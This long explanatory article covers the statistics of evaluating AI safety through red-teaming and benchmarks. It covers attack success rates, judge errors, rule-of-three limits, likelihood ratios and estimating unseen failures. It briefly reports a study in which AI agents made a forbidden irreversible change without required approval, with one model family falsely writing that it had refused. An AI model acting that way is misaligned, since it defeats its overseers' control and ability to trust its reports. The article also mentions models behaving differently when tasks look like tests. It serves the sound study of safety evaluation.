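Suppose model A fails on 2% of tries and model B on 10%. One campaign tries each request 200 times on A and counts the request as a success if any try works. Another tries each request once on B. The reported success rate is 98% for A and 10% for B, although B is five times as likely to fail on any one try.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request and the second on a single reply. They also sent a small Llama 2 model harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful, so a high success rate after many tries may have little to do with the jailbreak.

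Developers' reports are also hard to compare. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic reported success rates from campaigns of 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported resistance to jailbreaks differently. Those numbers can't be used to rank the two models.

The judge can distort a comparison even when the number of tries is the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models truly fail on half of all attempts, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time about each. For 100 attempts on each model, their figures imply these counts:

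| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attempts the judge counts by mistake | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The models are equally safe, but B looks worse because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on its replies. This can happen in practice. Other researchers noticed that two judges often mistook a particular safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

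Measured attack success rates also depend on which requests are tested. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which breaks no reasonable policy. Answering it doesn't make a model dangerous, but it raises the measured success rate. Models complied with between 31% and 52% of the set without any jailbreak.

Comparisons are more reliable within one campaign. In Anthropic's automated red-teaming for Fable 5, an attacker had 400 turns and could go back and retry whenever the safeguards blocked it. SC Media reports that attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. A gap that large under the same procedure is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger. But Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and unlike real attacks, so the 5.4% is not an estimate of how often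 a real attacker would succeed.

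## How much does a clean result prove, in numbers?

A clean result is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed the same test. For a fixed list of prompts, school mathematics is enough to calculate that probability. A clean result on a few hundred prompts is good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. For a search by skilled people, the calculation also requires knowing how often the search would find a fault that exists, which developers rarely publish.

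### The chance of missing a fault

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a fraction p of some kind of request. If the requests are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 100 requests has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. A model that fails once in 1,000 has a 59% chance, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 95% chance.

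We can also ask which failure rates a clean result rules out. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. For 520 prompts, it gives a limit of 0.58%. The exact calculation gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts.

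The rule became known through medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has performed 100 such operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

The 0.57% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what we knew about the model beforehand. The model that fails once in 1,000 requests is well under the limit and will probably pass the test, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once for a user who sends it 1,000 such requests.

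Treating the upper limit as the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose model A passes all 100 of its prompts and model B fails 5 of 1,000. The 95% upper limits are about 3% for A and 1% for B, so someone who compares the limits will choose B, even though only B failed any prompts. B may be the better choice, but the limits differ mostly because B was tested on more prompts.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits may backfire when people use them in later calculations. It recommends starting from everything already known about the risk. Starting from ignorance gives no single answer, because ignorance can be represented in several ways. After 520 clean prompts, two standard representations give expected failure rates of 0.19% and 0.10%.

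### How far a clean result should change our minds

The likelihood ratio measures how much more confident a clean result should make us that the system is safe, which a limit does not. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. We multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 reduces them to a tenth.

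Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety benchmarks. The main examples compare an unsafe model that fails at rate p with an acceptable one that fails half as often, because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

If an unsafe model fails 0.1% of tests and an acceptable one fails 0.05%, the unsafe model has a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests and the acceptable one has a 77% chance, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the model was 50% likely to be unsafe should lower that to 44% after a clean result. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the 50% falls to about 7%.

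For a fixed list of prompts, a clean result is the strongest evidence the test can give that the model is acceptable. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that a single result can produce within a given testing budget. Reformatting or averaging the results afterwards can't raise this ceiling, because doing so adds no information. A more sensitive judge can raise it by catching failures that the first judge missed.

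The next table shows how many independent prompts a test needs for a clean result to support different claims, for four values of p. The false pass rate is the chance that the unsafe model passes the whole test.

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a stated limit, about 3/n | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds that the model is unsafe are 2 times smaller | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
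| The false pass rate is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds are 10 times smaller | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds are 100 times smaller | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If a failure is ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times longer. Kaur examined eight public benchmarks, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven have enough prompts to keep the false pass rate below 5% when p is 1%, but none has enough when p is 0.1%.

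How much a clean result lowers the odds that a model is unsafe depends on what counts as acceptable. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one fails half as often, the two are hard to tell apart because the acceptable model might easily fail the test too. It then takes 458 prompts without a failure to make the odds 10 times smaller. If an acceptable model practically never fails, 230 are enough.

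How much evidence to demand depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should allow the release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Reaching those odds from even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 0.01, or 915 clean prompts at p = 1%. If other evidence has already brought the odds down to 1 to 10, 458 clean prompts are enough.

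Kaur also calculates the rarest failure that a benchmark can usefully test for. If 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone can run, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe when the unsafe model fails less than about once in 72,000 requests. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The 100,000 limit is an assumption, and automated testing may exceed it. In Anthropic's 2026 bounty, one design received 695,000 queries, though people wrote many of them in response to earlier replies, so they were far from independent.

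Comparing two models takes more prompts than showing that one model rarely fails. If an old model fails 1% of the time and a new one fails 0.5% of the time, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's prompts, they would have a 23% chance.

### Can a clean result outweigh a failure?

Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean result is sometimes stronger evidence than a failure. The mathematics is simple. An unsafe model is twice as likely as an acceptable one to fail on any given prompt, so seeing exactly one failure in n prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 2e^(−np/2), twice that of a clean result. The two results carry equal weight in opposite directions when the ratios multiply to 1:

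e^(−np/2) × 2e^(−np/2) = 1

p = ln 2 / n ≈ 0.69/n

For 520 prompts, this crossing point is p = 0.13%. The table shows how each result changes the odds that the model is unsafe.

| Failure rate if unsafe | Failures expected if unsafe | Failures expected if acceptable | Effect of no failures on the odds | Effect of one failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 2.6 | ÷ 14 | ÷ 6.8 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 1.3 | ÷ 3.7 | ÷ 1.8 |
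| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.26 | ÷ 1.3 | × 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.052 | 0.026 | ÷ 1.03 | × 1.9 |
| 0.001% | 0.0052 | 0.0026 | ÷ 1.003 | × 2.0 |

In the first two rows, a single failure makes the model look safer, because an unsafe model would probably have failed more often. At a rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than one failure, as Kaur says, but both favour the acceptable model. At rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%, and only there, one failure counts against the model but less strongly than a clean result counts in its favour.

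All this applies to how often a model fails. For catastrophic harms, the question that matters is often whether the model can produce a certain harmful output at all. If testers wrongly confirm such an output one time in a hundred, a confirmed output multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 100. A clean result hardly changes those odds when the output is rare.

### Skilled search

A fixed list of prompts runs into a rare fault only by luck, but a skilled tester goes looking for it. The same mathematics works for both if we replace the failure rates with two probabilities:

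- q₁ is the chance that the search finds harm in an unsafe system.
- q₀ is the chance that the same search finds harm in an acceptable system.

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The first three rows of this table use Kaur's illustrative figures, and the last two are further invented examples.

| q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Odds that the system is unsafe |
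|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 9 times smaller |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 1.5 times smaller |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.8 times smaller |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 10 times smaller |

The search in the first row is so efficient that testers would need about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark to get as much evidence, if the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 requests. The search in the second row is just as good at breaking unsafe systems, but it also breaks most acceptable ones. Five independent clean results from it reduce the odds only by a factor of 7.6, less than one clean result from the first search does.

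So the evidence comes from the gap between q₁ and q₀. An attack success rate measured on unsafe systems gives only q₁, which is 90% in each of the first three rows.

The ratio of the two chances of a clean result matters more than the gap between them. The gap is 0.4 in the fourth row and only 0.09 in the last, but the last search gives much better evidence because an unsafe system gets past it only 1% of the time, while an acceptable one gets past it 10% of the time. If q₀ stays the same, a clean result from a search that misses 1% of unsafe systems is ten times as strong as evidence as one from a search that misses 10%.

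A search can have a high q₀ because acceptable systems aren't perfect. A persistent tester may extract one mildly harmful answer, or an automated judge may mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. A strict definition of success lowers q₀. In Anthropic's first bounty, only a universal jailbreak counted as success, so an isolated lapse didn't. This rule must also have lowered q₁, because a universal jailbreak is hard to find even in an unsafe system.

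### Why a campaign counts as one trial

An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ only if each attempt has the same chance p of success, independent of the others. If the expert doesn't know the technique that would break the model, the hundredth prompt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

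Counting prompts as trials can greatly exaggerate the evidence. If a campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 finds nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 9. Splitting the same campaign into five parts and counting each as a full trial would make the odds seem to fall by a factor of 59,049. According to Kaur, a real second trial starts again with a different tester, or a different random seed for an automated attack, and no shared information.

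Even people who work separately may have the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe system's flaw requires a technique none of the testers knows. Otherwise, each tester has a 90% chance of finding it. The chance that n testers all miss the flaw is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ

This is 19% for one tester, 11% for two and about 10% for any larger number, so hiring more than two people with the same background would barely help.

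It is therefore hard to say how many independent trials took place in Anthropic's first bounty. The 405 people invited didn't all work as one team, so there was probably more than one. But they all had the same questions, and many presumably knew the same published jailbreaks, so there were far fewer than 405. They may also have shared blind spots, since participants in the 2026 bounty missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found.

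### Measuring the search itself

Testers can estimate q₁ by running the search on a positive control, a system known to have the fault, and counting how often they find it. The control might be a model without its safeguards or one with a deliberately planted fault. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never publish how often their procedure finds the fault.

A few runs on the control aren't enough to estimate q₁ precisely. Suppose testers find the fault in 9 out of 10 runs. The best estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the 95% lower limit is about 0.61. If q₀ is 0.1, a clean result on the real system makes the odds that it has the fault 9 times smaller if q₁ is 0.9, but only 2.3 times smaller if q₁ is 0.61. Even 10 successes out of 10 give a lower limit of only 0.74, for the same reason that a few clean prompts can't rule out a modest failure rate.

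The control must also resemble the system under test. q₁ will be too high if the planted fault is easier to find than a natural one, or if the real system behaves better when a task looks like a test and the control does not.

q₀ is even harder to measure, because testers need a system they know to be acceptable. If they know only that q₀ is at most 0.3, they can use 0.3 in the formula to get a cautious answer. With q₁ at 0.9, the odds then fall by a factor of 7 instead of 9.

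### Related prompts and repeated runs

The prompts in a benchmark aren't fully independent either. Test designers often write a few dozen templates and produce several variations of each. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others.

Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry about the same information:

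effective size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Suppose 520 prompts come from 52 families of ten. The effective size is 520 if ρ is 0, but only 52 if ρ is 1, because nine of the ten prompts in each family add nothing. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective size to 274, which raises the rule-of-three limit from 0.57% to 1.1%.

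The formula is approximate. Kaur prefers a fuller model in which each family has its own failure rate, and for this example that model gives a limit of about 0.8%. With both methods, a clean result on 520 related prompts is weaker evidence than one on 520 independent prompts.

Sampling a prompt more than once creates a similar problem. In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that failed but not the share of responses, which are what users receive.

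Testers shouldn't stop at one run. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, had AI agents do office tasks in a simulated company and compared the company's database before and after each run. One task required the agent to wait for a committee's approval before making an irreversible change. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would come out clean 84% of the time, and it would take 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this failure at least once.

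The study covered nine models and 20 tasks, and no model caused damage on every run of any task. One family of models made the forbidden change while writing that it had refused, so a judge who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

The calculation can also account for failures that the judge misses. FAR.AI's automated judges missed about a third of successful jailbreaks in biology. If a judge recognises only two-thirds of harmful replies, 520 clean verdicts show only that the rate of recognised failures is below 0.57%. The limit on the real rate is 0.57% divided by two-thirds, or about 0.86%.

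### From test prompts to real use

These limits apply only to the kind of prompts in the test. If a model is safe in English but fails on every request in Zulu, an English test will come out clean no matter how long it is. To conclude anything about real use, we need a reason to think the test resembles it.

If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, and the model behaves the same in both, the real failure rate is at most ten times the test rate. The limit of 0.57% then becomes 5.7%. If the test leaves out a kind of request that occurs in real use, there is no such multiple, and the clean result sets no limit on the real failure rate.

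Safety benchmarks probably don't resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Some difference is expected, because the benchmarks imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. They may resemble real attacks well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

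A developer may also have trained a model to refuse the exact prompts in an old public benchmark such as AdvBench, which dates from 2023. An unsafe model would then pass as easily as a safe one, and a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 1 regardless of the number of prompts.

Dangerous tasks often take several steps, which makes it harder to estimate real risk from test results. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass a series of milestones, for example to set up its own computing infrastructure. Evaluators prepare a starting point just before each milestone and let the agent try from there. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tries at each.

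At 97.5% confidence, these 40 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 9% at every milestone. The chance of four successes in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. What follows depends on what happens after a failure:

- If the agent has to go back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. Its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.
- If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. Its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 10 attempts.

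The same clean record therefore supports a much weaker claim about an agent that can save its work. Both figures also rest on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state this assumption, but the test can't check it.

### An old problem in safety-critical software

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced the same statistical problem decades ago. Civil aircraft computers often have to meet a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated what it would take to test for such a target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

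Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy day and night would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. By the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to last three times as long as these average waits to show with 95% confidence that the system met the target.

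Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what to expect of a program that has already run for some time without failing. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate, and the program has run for t₀ hours, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. For a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

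Someone with good reasons to trust the program can start from a stronger belief, but then most of the final confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want an even chance that a program will last a million hours but can run it for only 1,000, so they essentially have to believe it has that chance before they start.

A developer's past record can be a reason for trust, but a weaker one than one might expect. If we know nothing about a method beforehand and it succeeds n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

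Faster computers have made long tests much easier to run. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, and stress that they never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show. But the longer a test runs, the more it matters whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Automated red-teaming has the same weakness, since a million prompts are of little use if the judge can't recognise the rare harmful reply.

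Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would support a similar claim about injuries.

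Waymo's latest safety analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and finds 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo accumulated those miles while operating on public roads, with crashes along the way, rather than in a failure-free test before release. That approach works when single failures are tolerable and people can learn from them, but it would be reckless for testing whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

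### What nobody has measured

Kaur admits that the mathematics is old and simple. The approach's main weakness is that most of the numbers in the formulas are guesses. Nobody knows how often an unsafe model would fail on requests about biological weapons, and the failure rates in Kaur's table are assumptions. The values of q₁ and q₀ are illustrations and don't describe any real search. People who disagree about the odds before the test will also disagree about them afterwards, even if they accept the same likelihood ratio.

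Developers publish little of what they know. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate given with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the reports gave the correlation between related prompts. Kaur proposes a template for publishing these figures, which would take developers little effort.

The calculations are most reliable when they show that a clean result on a fixed benchmark proves little. They assume that the prompts are independent, the judge misses no failures and the test resembles real use. When these assumptions are wrong, a clean result usually proves even less. If 520 prompts can't distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 requests from a safer one under these assumptions, they won't in practice.

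They are much less useful for judging a skilled search that found nothing. If the participants in Anthropic's first bounty had a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe system and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one, their clean result divided the odds that the system was unsafe by 9. If they had only a 30% chance of breaking an unsafe one, it divided those odds by about 1.3. Anthropic published the number of people it invited, the estimated hours and the prize money, but those figures are consistent with either case.

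## Can the rate at which failures turn up tell us how many remain?

We can use the rate to estimate roughly how soon the same search would find a new failure, but it is a poor guide to how many remain. A thousand very rare failures can produce the same low rate as one that is a thousand times more common. The estimates also assume that testers try things at random and that the system stays the same, and neither is true of most red-teaming.

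### What a flat curve hides

Testers can plot the number of distinct kinds of failure they have found against the number of attempts. This discovery curve usually rises steeply at first, because common failures turn up early, and then flattens. A flat curve does not by itself show that few failures are left.

If failure i turns up on any one attempt with probability pᵢ, the number of kinds we should expect to find in n attempts is

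S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a system has 50 common kinds of failure, each with a 1 in 100 chance of turning up on any attempt, and 1,000 rare kinds, each with a one in a million chance. After 1,000 attempts, testers will almost certainly have found all 50 common kinds and, on average, one rare kind. Another 1,000 attempts would reveal only about one more, so the graph of kinds found is nearly flat at about 51, although about 999 remain. If the public then sends the system a million similar requests, about 630 of the remaining kinds will appear.

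### Failures seen only once

The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds of failure that testers have seen exactly once. It is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen once in n attempts, then

chance that the next attempt shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

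If 20 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt shows a new kind is about 2%. This is because 20 of the attempts, or 2%, each showed a kind of failure that the other 999 did not, and attempt 1,001 should be much like the rest.

Ecologists use a related formula, Chao1, to estimate how many species they have missed:

unseen kinds ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

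where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If testers saw 20 kinds once and 10 kinds twice, the formula suggests that 20 more remain. It works badly when the remaining failures are very rare. In the example with 1,000 rare kinds, testers would usually have seen no kind exactly twice, so the formula would not give an answer at all.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both formulas to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme treated each path through the program's code as a species and ran a popular fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week. The totals in the last column come from the Chao1 formula.

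| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |

The Good-Turing figure was useful. New paths became about nine times rarer between the first check and the second, but the time since the last new path fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, which on its own might have suggested that discovery was speeding up. The estimated totals were less reliable. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the total implied after 24 hours.

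The fuzzer never crashed the library, so no crash was seen exactly once, and applying Good-Turing to crashes would give a risk of zero. Counting paths avoids this problem. Any new kind of crash would count as a new path, so the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same argument for testing in general. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent of a path, so this method is hard to apply to a red-teaming campaign that found no failures.

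### When can a developer stop?

The Good-Turing estimate can also mislead a developer who checks it after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough, because the developer will tend to stop after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers an upper limit that stays valid no matter how often the developer checks it.

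They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after a language model had identified the failures and software had grouped them into 538 kinds. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that another session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. That is a modest guarantee for so much testing, but it gives the developer an upper limit on the risk of meeting an unseen kind of failure.

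The answer depends on how finely testers sort the failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts fail. Good-Turing gives a 5% chance of a new kind of failure on the next attempt if testers treat every failure as a separate kind, but 0% if they put all 50 in one category. Li and colleagues suggest one sensible rule, which is to count a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have prevented it.

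The guarantee also requires test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, and it covers only how often new failures occur. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a very unlikely failure could do enormous harm, and that no amount of sampling can set an upper limit on that harm. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good-Turing to machine learning more broadly and counts situations that a dataset covers too thinly as well as those it misses entirely.

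### Two teams and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This is capture-recapture, and it works for failures too. Suppose one team finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 12 are the same. The first team had found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%, so its own 40 failures are probably about 40% of the total:

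total ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Between them the teams found 58, which leaves 42 unseen.

The calculation assumes that the teams search independently. The next table shows how the estimate for the same system changes when they don't.

| How the teams work | Failures in common | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| They think alike | 24 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
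| They divide up the subject | 3 | 400 | 67 | 333 |

Even teams working separately can overlap more than the formula assumes, because both find the easy failures. Suppose there are 50 easy and 50 hard failures, and each of two teams finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team finds 40 failures, and about 25 of these are found by both, so together they find about 55. The formula estimates a total of 64, which would leave 9 unseen, but 45 actually are.

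In computer security, people searching separately seem to find few of the same flaws. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well AI finds software flaws, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unpublished vulnerabilities each year. This suggests that many remain, although the holders may also be looking in different places from everyone else. The survey calls it an open question whether finding flaws ever uses them up. One study found no clear decline in mature software, while another found a decline in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits.

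There may not be a definite number to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is practically unlimited, and that organisations should put more effort into fixing flaws quickly than into trying to find them all. It also points out that whether something is a vulnerability depends on the security policy, which differs between organisations and changes over time. The same is true of AI, where a detailed answer about explosives may be a failure in a children's tutor but normal in software for mining engineers.

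### Why the last failures cost so much

Software engineers also estimate remaining faults with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to past discoveries and extend it. The result depends heavily on which curve they choose. Suppose testers find about 10 failures in the first week and 5 in the second. The rate might keep halving, or it might be 10 divided by the number of the week:

| Assumed pattern | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Total after 5 weeks | Found in the next 95 weeks |
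|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every week | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | about 19 | fewer than 1 |
| 10 ÷ week number | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 | about 23 | about 29 |

With such small numbers, chance could easily hide the difference during the first five weeks. But testers will think they have finished if they assume the first pattern, and that they are less than halfway through if they assume the second. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), after a rush of reports in the first week, discoveries in bug bounties tend to follow a power law, the slower decline in the second row.

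Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found a similar pattern in almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines, but finding a steadily growing number of new bugs in the same time took exponentially more. They recorded long campaigns and calculated what would have happened if the inputs had come faster, rather than running thousands of machines. The calculation assumed that machines could share their discoveries instantly. Real machines can't, so the number needed is probably higher.

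If failures range from common to extremely rare, we should expect each tenfold increase in effort to find about as many new kinds as the last. Suppose five kinds turn up about once in 1,000 attempts, five once in 10,000, five once in 100,000 and so on. Each tenfold increase then finds about five more.

In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google's fuzzers find nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, so Google uses 100 times as many and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find up to five more in a month. Finding few new failures is fairly reassuring in this case, because few attackers have that many machines. It is much less reassuring if the attacker has a better method, since a skilled person may directly find a failure that random inputs would almost never reach.

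### Forecasting failures from near misses

Simple counts treat all safe replies alike, but some are close calls. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. If a query gets dangerous instructions 3 times in 10,000 tries, its elicitation probability is about 0.03%. A test that tried it only once would almost certainly record a safe reply.

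The highest probabilities matter most, because the most dangerous queries account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the score exceeded by one query in n rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

ψ(n) = c + d × ln n

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods. The researchers fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same fraction, which is two-thirds in this invented example.

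| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no failures. Yet according to the forecast, wider use will bring queries that fairly often cause a failure.

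Many weak queries can also add up to a serious risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed.

### How good were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological topics, such as how to make a particular poison. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others was to draw a harmful reply. In most of these experiments, they measured the chance that a model would give one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate this without generating thousands of replies.

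The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

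A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The main method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of only about 1.5-fold. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. The method also predicted well how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though a model may act differently when it has real tools.

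The forecasts can fail for several reasons. The line is fitted to only ten scores, so an unusual test set can tilt it. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the scores follow a straight line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to hundreds of thousands of queries, while popular models receive billions.

The forecast's most serious limit is that the test queries and the later ones must come from the same distribution. If someone invents a new kind of jailbreak, the forecast doesn't cover it, because its queries fall outside the distribution that the researchers measured. Jones and colleagues also did not study attackers who, like red-teamers, adjust their queries in response to the model.

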